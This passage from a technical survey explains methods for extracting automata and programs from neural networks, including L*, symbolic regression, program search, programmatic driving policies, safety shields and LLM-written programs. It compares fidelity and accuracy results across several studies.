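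Balanced brackets gave a more orderly result. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of brackets and letters, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. No finite automaton recognises balanced brackets of unlimited depth, but each successive hypothesis accepted them up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. For the GRU, this pattern ended after depth 8 because the next counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepts. The automaton that followed no longer described balanced brackets at any depth.

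### Random tests instead of hidden states

A purely black-box method has to answer equivalence queries without the hidden states. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) proposed testing the hypothesis on random strings. Any string on which the hypothesis and the teacher disagree serves as a counterexample, and if none is found, the algorithm accepts the hypothesis. With enough draws, the final hypothesis is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability it is wrong on only a small share of strings from the same distribution. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* credits Mayr and Yovine with adapting this version of L* to neural networks. The method works for any architecture.

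Random tests are enough for simple languages. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita languages with random tests alone. This took about 10 seconds per language, compared with under a second for their own method.

On balanced brackets random tests did much worse. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so the chance that a random string of length 4 is "(())" is 1 in 614,656. In 400 seconds, random sampling found two counterexamples for the GRU and three for the LSTM, and the automata handled nesting only to depths 2 and 3. The method that used hidden states reached depth 8 on both networks, with a fidelity of 99.98% on the training strings:

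| Network | Depth, hidden states | Depth, random tests | Fidelity, hidden states | Fidelity, random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 8 | 2 | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| LSTM | 8 | 3 | 99.98% | 94.19% |

Angluin's guarantee covers only the distribution from which the random strings are drawn, so these results are consistent with it. Almost no uniformly drawn string contains nested, balanced brackets, so an automaton that misclassifies every string that does can still be approximately correct. Drawing strings that resemble the training data would give a more useful guarantee, but this requires knowing what such strings look like.

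### Transformers and language models

A transformer carries no state from one symbol to the next, so what to divide into regions is less obvious. According to Adriaensen and Maene, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then correspond to those of the recurrent network. They instead use the transformer's own internal values, taken just before the final step that turns them into an output. Each string produces one such vector, which can serve as the state reached after reading that string.

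They also extend L* to Moore machines, which are finite automata whose states can carry any label, not just "accept" or "reject". The cells of the observation table then hold labels, and the rest of the algorithm hardly changes. The extended algorithm can be used to study networks trained on other tasks, such as predicting which symbols may come next.

Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers on seven regular languages, using strings of length 32, and tested them on strings of length 100. For five of the languages, they extracted the exact target machine in all three runs, usually in about a fifth of a second. They conclude that the method recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language.

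On parity, the transformers did no better than chance at the end of the long test strings. Even so, two of the three extractions returned the correct two-state parity machine in under a quarter of a second. On average over the three runs, the extracted machines matched the transformers' labels on only about half of those late positions, which is also chance level. The transformers were right on short strings, and the search for counterexamples examined only short strings before it stopped, so it produced a program that solves the task but does not describe the network. Anyone who checked the machine only against the target language would have wrongly concluded that the transformer had learned parity.

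A second experiment had the opposite outcome. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. For one language, which contains only strings made up entirely of 1s, the training data therefore had no 0s. On test strings that included 0s, these networks had 0% accuracy at the late positions. The extracted machines matched the networks at every position, a fidelity of 100%. Each was the target machine without its dead-end state, which every string containing a 0 should reach. The missing state explains the networks' failure, which the accuracy score alone does not.

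Language models produce probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings, so the method has to be adapted. In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues set a threshold, treating a recurrent language model as accepting a string if it gives every symbol, and then the end of the string, at least a certain probability. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, instead fill the observation table with conditional probabilities and treat them as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. This version needs only the network's outputs and produces an automaton with probabilities on its transitions. The tolerance is necessary because a network rarely gives exactly the same probability after two different prefixes, but it makes grouping rows into states harder, since row A can be close enough to row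 B to count as equal, and B to C, when A and C are too far apart.

### Large alphabets, noise and counting

The table grows with the alphabet. If each upper row stands for one state, an automaton with $n$ states over $m$ symbols needs $nm + 1$ different rows. The parity example has 5 rows, and the 134-state hypothesis for email addresses, with 38 symbols, has 5,093. Each new ending requires up to one further run of the network per row. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a two-state automaton would need 100,001 rows.

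L* also cannot tolerate noise. It treats every answer from the network as part of the language to be learned, so if the network makes scattered mistakes on long strings, the automaton keeps gaining states. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues trained networks on random automata with ten states and ten symbols, and the networks reached average accuracies of only 74% to 79%. None of the extractions finished. For the smaller LSTMs, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average automaton from 116 to 810 states, but fidelity on strings of length 10 rose only from 84% to 89%. The comparison with the abstraction took less than 1.5 seconds on average. L* spent most of the time filling in its table, and in every 1,000-second run at least one update took more than five minutes. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a more efficient variant of L* would help.

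Some networks do not behave like any small finite automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that a recurrent network's language may not be regular, even if the network was trained on a regular language and generalises well. LSTMs can learn to count, and no finite automaton can count without limit. (Strictly speaking, the network has finitely many states, because a computer stores each hidden value with limited precision, but there are far too many to list.) On such a network, L* can keep producing larger automata indefinitely.

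The sequence of automata can still be informative. For balanced brackets, a reader can guess the general rule from the first few automata. Weiss and colleagues report that Yellin and Weiss (2021) automated this step. Their algorithm generalises the successive hypotheses from L* into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe nesting to any depth.

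## Searching for a program that fits the network's recorded outputs

L* can build an automaton directly from a network's answers because each state has its own pattern of answers in the table. Programs that count, do arithmetic or compare sensor readings can't be built this way, so researchers record the network's outputs on a set of inputs, generate candidate programs and keep the one that best fits those outputs.

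### Trying every program

The simplest search tries every program in order of length, so the first one that fits is also the shortest. But the number of programs grows very quickly. Take a language with three leaves, $x$, $y$ and 1, and two operators, + and ×, each of which joins two expressions. An expression with $n$ operators has $n+1$ leaves, so the number of expressions is

$$C_n \times 2^n \times 3^{n+1}$$

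where $C_n$ is the number of ways to place the brackets (1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 for one to five operators).

| Operators | Expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 216 |
| 3 | 3,240 |
| 4 | 54,432 |
| 5 | 979,776 |
| 10 | about 3 trillion |

A computer that tests a million expressions a second takes one second to test those with five operators and 35 days to test those with ten. Most useful languages have more kinds of operators and leaves than this one, so the search becomes impractical at even smaller expression sizes.

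Many of these expressions are equivalent. For example, $x + y$ equals $y + x$, and $x \times 1$ equals $x$. The 18 expressions with one operator compute only nine functions that a leaf does not, and the 216 with two operators add only 28 more. A bottom-up search runs each new expression on the recorded inputs and discards it if an expression it already has gives the same outputs. It builds longer expressions only from those it keeps, so each discard also rules out every longer expression that would have contained the discarded one. The number of expressions still grows exponentially, but more slowly.

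This pruning depends on the recorded inputs. If $x$ is 0 or 1 in all of them, $x \times x$ and $x$ give the same outputs, and the search discards $x \times x$. If the network squares its input, a query with $x = 2$ would expose the mistake, but the search would have to recover the programs it had discarded.

A search can also avoid some duplicate programs without running them. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses dozens of "antipatterns", which are rules that ban redundant or unhelpful forms. One bans "if not b then A else B" because "if b then B else A" does the same.

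Since a short program rarely matches a network on every input, the search also needs a way to compare imperfect programs. A common score adds the number of mismatches to a penalty for length, and lower scores are better:

$$\text{score}(p) = \text{mismatches}(p) + \lambda\,|p|$$

The value of $\lambda$ can determine which program the search returns. Suppose again that a network is right on 950 of 1,000 inputs. The correct rule for the task has 10 symbols and mismatches the network on its 50 errors, while a 25-symbol program mismatches it on 10 inputs. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 60 and 35, so the search returns the longer program, which reproduces most of the network's errors. With $\lambda = 5$, the scores are 100 and 135, so it returns the correct rule.

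### Searching for formulas

Symbolic regression is the same kind of search, with formulas as the programs and numbers as the outputs. AI Feynman, a system for recovering physics formulas, includes a brute-force search. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, explains that brute force can work when formulas contain only operators, integers and variables, because there are finitely many up to a given size. Checks for symmetry and consistent physical units reduce the work further. But many formulas contain real-valued constants such as 3.97, and a computer can't list every possible value.

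Cranmer's system, PySR, uses an evolutionary search. By default it starts with 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas, each about as simple as $3.2 + x$. It repeatedly draws a few formulas from a population, usually picks the one with the best score, and alters a copy or combines it with part of another formula. The result replaces the oldest formula in the population, which helps stop the population from settling too early on one kind of formula. PySR also exchanges formulas between populations.

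After a round of changes, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It doesn't simplify after every change, because a redundant formula may be an intermediate step towards a good one. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ simplifies to 0, but changing one $x$ to $y$ turns it into $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$.

PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each length, so the user can see how much accuracy each extra symbol adds and then choose a formula. It can fit outputs from a scientific instrument or a neural network, and Cranmer had earlier proposed using symbolic regression to interpret networks. Symbolic regression is also one component of MIPS and of the Discrete Transformer, a network designed for conversion into code.

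### Local search for C-RASP programs

Jiang and colleagues apply model checkers to C-RASP and also present what they describe as the first automatic method for finding C-RASP programs from examples. The user fixes the number of Boolean rules, the number of counting rules and the largest constant. This leaves a finite set of programs, but far too many to list, so the method starts with one program and repeatedly changes it.

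Each step rewrites the right-hand side of a single rule. The search may draw an entirely new right-hand side or make a small edit, such as swapping "and" for "or", adding or removing a "not", changing $<$ to $\le$, or replacing one symbol. Each right-hand side has to stay simple, so a complicated program must build up its logic through rules that refer to earlier rules, as the bracket program does. The score, which the search tries to lower, is

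$$E(P) = 1000 \cdot \text{mis}(P) + 200 \cdot \text{unreach}(P) + 100 \cdot \text{size}(P)$$

Here $\text{mis}$ is the number of examples the program misclassifies, $\text{unreach}$ penalises parts of the program that do not affect its output, and $\text{size}$ is the size of its syntax tree.

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a program whose neighbours are all worse. Simulated annealing, a standard remedy, always accepts a new program whose score is equal or lower, and accepts one whose score is higher by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls during the search, so worse programs are accepted less often as it goes on. Jiang and colleagues start with $T = 1$, multiply it by 0.9995 at every step and raise it by a fifth every 4,000 steps. They limit the search to 100,000 steps and 300 seconds.

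With these settings, the search should almost never accept a worse program. Every change in the score is a multiple of 100, so the search accepts even the smallest worsening with probability at most $e^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{43}$. Unless the software rescales the scores, the search effectively moves only to equal or better programs and can get stuck.

Jiang and colleagues gave the search 1,000 strings per language, half inside the language and half outside, and held back a fifth of them for testing. Of 18 languages that C-RASP can express, the search fitted 13 perfectly, on both the training and the test strings, in between 1.6 and 90 seconds. The table shows a selection, along with the four languages that C-RASP cannot express:

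| Language | Expressible in C-RASP | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's, in that order | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 7 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | yes | 99.75% | 99.5% |
| At least one a | yes | 93.12% | 92.5% |
| Parity | no | 83.12% | 82.5% |
| Tomita 3 | no | 79.25% | 78.0% |
| Tomita 5 | no | 79.44% | 71.7% |
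| Tomita 6 | no | 75.75% | 71.48% |

The last four all depend on whether some count is odd, even or a multiple of three, which C-RASP cannot test, so the failures agree with the theory. But a failed search is weak evidence that no program exists. When the task was to check for at least one a, which takes a single comparison, $1 \le \#a$, the search still misclassified about 7% of the training strings. A fairly good fit is also weak evidence that the language suits the task. The parity program was right on more than 80% of the test strings, although no C-RASP program can compute parity at every length.

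All these scores measure accuracy on the tasks, not fidelity to a network. The labels came from the definition of each language, not from a network's outputs, and Jiang and colleagues describe their algorithm as finding a program "without going through a transformer".

The same search could run on a network's outputs, and it might return a very different program. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on many of the same languages. One was Tomita 7, whose strings consist of a block of a's, then b's, then a's, then b's, any of which may be empty. The transformer was right on 66.4% of strings of up to 50 symbols, so a correct program's fidelity to it on those strings would be only 66.4%.

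Jiang and colleagues also used the search to shorten existing C-RASP programs. A model checker compared each candidate with the original program. It either confirmed that the two accept the same strings or returned a string on which they differ, which was then added to the examples. This worked within the time limit for 15 of the 18 languages, including "at least one a". But the model checker needs a reference program that it can analyse. If the reference were a network, the counterexamples would have to come from somewhere else, such as random tests or the hidden-state comparison that Weiss and colleagues used with L*.

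### When the program chooses its own inputs

A controller's inputs depend on its own actions, whereas the examples in the C-RASP experiments do not depend on which candidate the search is testing. If a program steers slightly further to the right than the neural driver it imitates, the car drifts towards the edge of the track. The neural driver never went there, so the record contains no examples of what to do. The program then makes a larger error, and the car drifts further. A program can therefore match the driver closely on every recorded input and still crash.

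The method of Verma and colleagues, Neurally Directed Program Search, deals with this by adding to the record as it goes:

1. Train a neural driver by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards it for driving fast along the middle of the track. Record its sensor readings and actions over one lap.
2. List programs that the sketch allows, shorter ones first, with blanks for the constants. Fill in the blanks so that each program's actions come close to the neural driver's. Race the closest programs and start from the one that earns the highest reward.
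3. Drive a lap with the current program and record the sensor readings. For each reading, ask the neural driver what it would have done, and add the answer to the record.
4. Among programs with a similar structure, choose the one closest to the neural driver on the enlarged record. Return to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 resembles DAgger, an earlier imitation learning algorithm. The neural driver has to remain available throughout the search, because a fixed log of its driving would not include the situations the program gets into.

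The sketch relies on a standard device from control engineering, the PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative). It computes an action from the present error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The sketch allows programs that switch between several of these controllers using if-then-else statements. In the acceleration program described earlier, both branches have the form

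$$\text{acceleration} = 3.97\,(t - r_k) + 0.01 \sum_{j=k-4}^{k} (t - r_j) + 48.79\,(r_{k-1} - r_k)$$

where $r_k$ is the engine speed at step $k$ and $t$ is a target. The target is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track, on the simulator's scale, and 0.40 otherwise. The program thus aims for a slightly lower engine speed when the car is off centre.

### Results on the race track

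Verma and colleagues ran the search on two tracks and removed one ingredient at a time. Each version had 12 hours to find a program that could finish the race:

| Driver | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-then-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a neural driver to imitate | 2:07.09 | none |
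| Program found without step 3 | none | none |
| Program found without a sketch | none | none |

Without step 3, the search found no program that could finish on either track. When it had no neural driver to imitate, it found only a slow program for the easier track and none for Aalborg. The if-then-else saved 0.04 seconds on the easier track, too little to matter. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up, notes that the simulator is not deterministic even with a fixed random seed.

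The programs do not copy the neural driver closely. They were 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg, and their steering varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 against the network's 0.60 on the easier track. With faulty sensors, the program was a better controller than the network but a poor guide to what the network would do. When Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position readings half of the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track and the program after 1,976.

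The programs finished on all four unseen tracks, while the neural drivers crashed on all four. Verma and colleagues present this as an advantage of programs. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with the reward's weight on forward speed halved. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete laps, and of those, 76% finished one unseen track and 69% the other. Of 15 trained on Aalborg, only 4 learned to complete laps, but all 4 finished both unseen tracks.

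So a neural network can transfer to new tracks if its training favours caution. But speed may not fully explain the difference in transfer. On the easier track, the cautious networks averaged 1 minute 17 seconds a lap, slower than the program's 1 minute 1 second, yet some failed on the unseen tracks and the program did not. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also fail to transfer if the search found ones that scored better on the training track.

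When no program allowed by the sketch can express what the neural driver does, the closest one may drive badly. Rajabpour and colleagues describe how PROPEL, the method in the 2019 follow-up, reduces this mismatch by training the network to stay close to behaviour that a program can express. This makes the network easier to describe, but the program then describes a network trained for that purpose rather than an existing one.

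### An imitating program as a safety shield

A program can also stay alongside the network and take over when the network is about to do something dangerous. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a pendulum that a network must keep upright. The network reads the angle $\eta$ and the angular velocity $\omega$ and outputs a push. Their sketch is a weighted sum of the two readings. The search starts with both weights at zero, runs the program and compares its pushes with those the network would have made in the same states. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference, with a large penalty for any unsafe state. The result was

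$$\text{push} = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

A pendulum that leans right and is falling to the right gets a strong push to the left.

Zhu and colleagues then try to prove that this program is safe. They look for a region that contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe state, and that the pendulum never leaves while the program controls it. If they can't find one, they try a smaller set of starting states, fit a program to it, and repeat with the starting states still uncovered. The final program is a chain of if-then-else statements that selects the formula for each region.

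At run time, the shield predicts where the network's next action would lead. If the resulting state is inside the safe region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action instead. Even a program that imitates the network poorly would keep the system safe if the proof succeeds, but a closer imitation should have to intervene less often. The proof assumes that the equations describing the pendulum are correct.

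Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. No shielded run became unsafe. The table shows four of the tasks:

| Task | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions by the shield | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, at most 23° from upright | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
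| Oscillator with 18 variables | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

On the pendulum, the shield intervened only 65 times in five million steps. It intervened far more often on the platoon because the network tended to output another unsafe action immediately after each correction. On the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe action and the rest were unnecessary.

On every task, the program alone took longer than the shielded network to bring the system to a steady state. On the self-driving task, the program took 514 steps on average, compared with 146 for the shielded network. This is a good reason to keep the network, and it also suggests that the two behave quite differently even when both are safe.

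Imitation again made the search easier. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pushes on the pendulum to between −1 and 1, they could not train a linear program directly, despite many attempts. When they searched instead for a program that imitated a trained network, they quickly found one that worked.

### Programs for game strategies

Two papers from 2026 describe ways to search for game-playing programs without imitating a network. Gumin and colleagues look for programs that score well in 14 games with continuous movement, including chases, dodgeball and football. They class the method of Verma and colleagues as "decompiling" networks and object that it needs a language expressive enough to mimic the network. Their own language is deliberately small. A character senses its surroundings mainly by measuring distances along straight lines, and the language has no operation for planning a route.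 The search still found short programs that steer around obstacles. In another game, it found a program that makes a mouse press a button repeatedly until cheese fills the map, and only then collect the cheese. Enumeration on one laptop processor, using the antipatterns to remove duplicates, did better than a language model that wrote whole programs. Combining the two worked best, with the model writing an outline and the enumerator filling in the gaps.

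In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) imitated people rather than a network. They took 1,297 positions and moves from online chess games between beginners and searched for logical rules that suggest the same moves. A rule might describe a fork, in which a piece moves to a square from which it attacks two others. Each rule applies only in some positions, so they reported its coverage, the share of positions in which it suggests a move, as well as how often that move is the one the player chose. They also used a chess engine to measure how much the suggested moves differ in quality from the players' moves. With Stockfish 14 as the engine, the rules' suggestions were closer in quality to the beginners' moves than random moves were. Random moves are a weak baseline, but the method would need little change to imitate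 a chess-playing network, which could supply a move for any position the researchers chose.

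## Programs written by a language model

Enumeration and local search are practical only in small languages, because the number of candidate programs grows so quickly with length. Given a few inputs and outputs, a language model trained on large amounts of code can write a plausible 20-line Python program without first trying all the shorter ones.

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Run the network on some inputs and record its outputs.
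2. Show the pairs to the language model and ask for a program that produces them.
3. Run the program on the recorded inputs.
4. Return any mismatches to the language model, perhaps along with the answers to new queries, and ask for a revised program.
5. Stop when the program matches well enough or the budget runs out, then measure its fidelity on inputs held back from the language model.

The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because step 3 exposes any program that does not fit the record. But it tends to write the sort of program that people write. A network that has learned a task imperfectly may follow a rule that nobody would write, and the model may then fail to propose it.

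### Recovering hidden programs

In a 2026 Stanford course project, Tey and Jiang tested the approach on targets whose true rules they knew. They used 11 short Python programs instead of networks, such as the rules of rock-paper-scissors, a triangle classifier and a grade calculator. They removed the function names and replaced revealing outputs with neutral labels so that a language model could not recognise a task from its vocabulary.

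In the first experiment, Tey and Jiang gave Qwen2.5-Coder, a small coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, a fixed set of input-output pairs and trained it by reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote eight programs per target, and each program earned a reward equal to the share of cases it passed. The training made programs like the better ones more likely, so mismatches changed the model's weights instead of its prompt.

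In the second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 chose its own queries. It had five turns, and in each it could pick inputs, see the outputs and revise its program. Here the reinforcement learning used 96 other programs. The table shows pass rates for some of the targets:

| Target | Fixed pairs, before training | Fixed pairs, after | Own queries, before training | Own queries, after |
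|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Season from month | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Dictionary lookup | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Grade calculator | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

The 0.91 average is optimistic because Tey and Jiang took each target's best score from any point in training. The best score came at step 1 for one target and at step 35 for another, so there may be no single version of the model that reached that average. They also tested the model on the same 11 targets they trained it on. That is legitimate if training is just a way to search for programs that fit, but it doesn't show that the trained model could recover a program it wasn't trained on. By step 35 the model had written 280 programs per target. A fairer comparison would let the untrained model write 280 programs per target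 too and keep the best, but Tey and Jiang don't report one.

When the model chose its own queries, the test programs were new to it, so the improvement does reflect a more general skill. After training, it tried boundary cases such as 0, −1 and the empty list more often. Its best program came in the last two turns for 8 of the 11 targets, up from 4 before training. But these scores are also for the best program from the five turns, and someone describing a real network would need more queries to find out which program to keep.

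Tey and Jiang attribute the difference between 0.91 and 0.61 to the difficulty of choosing queries. But the two experiments used different language models, and only the first trained on its test targets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the queries.

They then applied the fixed-pairs method to a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave Gemini the cost, floor area and distance to school of randomly generated houses and asked whether to buy each one. The recovered program answers "yes" if the cost is below 150,000, the area is above 1,000 square feet and the distance is above 0.2. It matched Gemini on 87% of held-out cases. The one-line program described earlier, which predicts Gemini's favourite of two numbers, matched on 72%.

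Tey and Jiang do not report how a program that always gives the same answer would score on either measure, or how often Gemini output "yes". If it output "no" for 87 of the 100 test houses, a program that always returns "no" would do as well as the three-part rule. The condition on distance is also odd because it favours houses further from the school. This may be a real quirk of Gemini or an accident of the sample. Querying Gemini on pairs of houses that differ only in distance, with one on each side of 0.2, would show which it is.

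A language model can also give different answers to the same question, which limits the fidelity of any program that always gives the same answer. Tey and Jiang acknowledge that such behaviour may have no short description. Unless we measure how consistently Gemini repeats its answers, we can't tell how much of the missing 13% a better program could recover.

### Choosing the queries

The grade calculator had the lowest score after training on fixed pairs. The language model usually found the right structure, a chain of if-then-else statements, but misplaced some thresholds, for example setting the cutoff for an A at 90 instead of 93. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, programs with these two cutoffs differ only on 90, 91 and 92, and ten random queries miss all three about 74% of the time. A learner that knows that 80 earns a B and 100 an A can find the cutoff in at most five queries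 by repeatedly halving the interval.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, measured how much a language model gains from choosing its queries. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to work out 100 programs that operate on lists, 46 formal languages and a formula from economics that ranks baskets of goods. Its scores levelled off after about ten random observations. Bayesian algorithms built for each task kept improving up to 100 observations, so the extra data contained useful information. When GPT-4o started with ten observations and then chose up to 50 queries, its scores rose on all three kinds of task.

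The better scores could come from more informative data or from the process of choosing it. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o its earlier queries and the answers as observations, without the reasoning behind the queries. It scored lower than when it had chosen the queries itself. Llama 3.3 also gained more from its own queries than from GPT-4o's. So part of the benefit comes from stating a hypothesis and testing it.

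Running a hypothesis on the observations already collected provides some of that benefit with less effort. One target returned the third element of a list, but GPT-4o concluded from random observations that it sorted the list first. The observations included the list [97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51], for which the target had returned 5, whereas the sorting rule gives 51. GPT-4o only had to describe its hypothesis, and nobody ran it. Step 3 of the loop would have rejected it. Needlessly complicated hypotheses accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on list programs that Geng and colleagues examined.

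Testing a hypothesis on the recorded observations is not enough for the formal languages, because the random observations were all strings in the language, and a rule that is too broad accepts every one of them. In one language, each string has some number of A's, the same number of B's and twice as many C's. The strings ABCC and AABBCCCC fit this rule, but they also fit "some A's, then some B's, then some C's". GPT-4o found the right rule by trying strings such as ABCCCC, which the target rejected.

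For the programs and languages, a second version of GPT-4o graded each hypothesis against a description of the true rule, and simplicity counted towards the grade, so the scores do not measure fidelity. Letting the model choose its own queries did not improve its results on a fourth kind of target, the rules of a board game, where each query required a whole board position and a move. Writing the hypothesis as Python code between queries did not help either. On list programs it reduced the score from 43.4 to 19.2, while free-form analysis raised it to 50.8.

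Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, leave the language model to write programs and let an algorithm choose the queries. (In Kant's terms, their task is synthesis.) The language model writes 64 candidate programs that should fit the examples so far. The algorithm discards those that don't fit, and weights the rest by how probable the language model finds them. It then looks for the input on which the remaining candidates disagree most. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the total weight of the candidates that output $y$ on input $x$, the expected information from querying $x$, in bits, is

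$$\text{gain}(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

If eight candidates have equal weights, an input on which they all give the same output has a gain of 0, because the answer cannot separate them. An input that splits them four against four has a gain of 1 bit, and one that splits them into four pairs has a gain of 2 bits. The algorithm queries the input with the highest gain and deletes every candidate that the answer contradicts. If too few remain, the language model writes new ones. Candidates that agree on all 64 test inputs count as one group, and the algorithm stops when a single group has more than half the total weight.

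Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of queries $T$ for an idealised version that tracks every possible program. If the group that contains the target starts with weight $p$, no more than a half, and every answer is guaranteed to provide at least $\gamma$ bits, then

$$T \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With $p = 1/64$ and $\gamma = 1$, the limit is six queries. But the algorithm can stop at the wrong group if that group fits every answer and started with more weight than the target's group.

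They tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, with six language models of between 3 and 32 billion parameters. A program counted as correct if an automatic search for counterexamples found none. The table shows results for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, starting from one example and with a limit of 30:

| How the queries were chosen | Examples used, 7B | Correct, 7B | Examples used, 32B | Correct, 32B |
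|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the language model | 19.6 | 14.9% | 11.1 | 25.0% |
| No queries, most heavily weighted group | 1 | 16.8% | 1 | 21.7% |
| At random | 10.0 | 21.3% | 11.6 | 35.3% |
| Highest gain | 9.0 | 23.0% | 10.8 | 33.5% |

The algorithm was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model running the whole process itself and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples, although one of the six models did worse with it. Little of this improvement came from the formula for the gain. Choosing queries at random within the same algorithm took about one more example, and accuracy differed by at most six percentage points across the selection rules tested.

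The random queries here came from a set of inputs that a language model had generated to resemble the examples, so they were already sensible. In the experiments on balanced brackets, by contrast, random strings almost never exposed an error. The rule for picking queries seems to matter much less once the set of possible queries is good.

Whether any candidate was correct mattered more. Depending on the language model, 13% to 49% of runs produced no program that fitted all the answers, and another 34% to 63% settled on a wrong program. Runs that returned a program used, on average, fewer than three of the 30 examples allowed. Chan and Cotterell trace this to overconfidence, since the language model's highest-weighted group was correct far less often than its weight implied.

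The method would need to change before it could describe a network, because it deletes a candidate after a single mismatch. This is right when the target is itself a program. But if a network makes errors on 5% of inputs, one query that lands on an error deletes the correct rule for the task, and further queries may delete every other short program too. Penalising each mismatch instead, as the scores used by search methods do, would let the method keep a good approximation.

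### Programs for attention heads

Although no short program reproduces a whole language model, one may reproduce a part of it. Hayes and colleagues applied the loop to attention heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A head's attention pattern on a sentence is a square table of weights. Each row shows how much one position takes from every position, and its weights add up to 1. The program has to predict the whole table from the text of the sentence alone.

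Hayes and colleagues recorded each head's patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and put a summary of the strongest weights into a prompt. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a Python function, which could use standard software for identifying grammar. The researchers showed the model the sentences on which its function did best and worst and asked for one revision. The run cost about $150 and produced one program for each of the 1,664 heads.

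They score a program by the overlap between its table $\hat{A}$ and the head's table $A$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a row of the head's table is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0), the smaller values at each position add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap for that row is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Some heads are easy to describe. For example, one in GPT-2's first layer gives almost all of each word's weight to the word itself, so a program that puts 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere would nearly match it.

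Hayes and colleagues also tried every program in the collection on every head. The best one was usually a program written for some other head:

| Model | Heads | Mean overlap, program written for the head | Mean overlap, best program in the collection | Heads best matched by another head's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 99.9% |

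An overlap of 0.61 means the program puts about three-quarters of the weight in the right place. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives higher means for the best programs, 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.74 for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. It also gives a mean of 0.79 for the 3B Llama. BERT's heads were the hardest to match. Hayes and colleagues suggest this is because the heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

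The language model was therefore not very good at describing the particular head it was shown. It was more useful as a source of varied patterns, and much of the success in matching programs to heads came from searching the collection. Many of the high-scoring programs are simple, and a large share of GPT-2's heads are best matched by programs that attend mainly to the first word. These programs describe those heads reasonably well but provide little information about the language the heads process.

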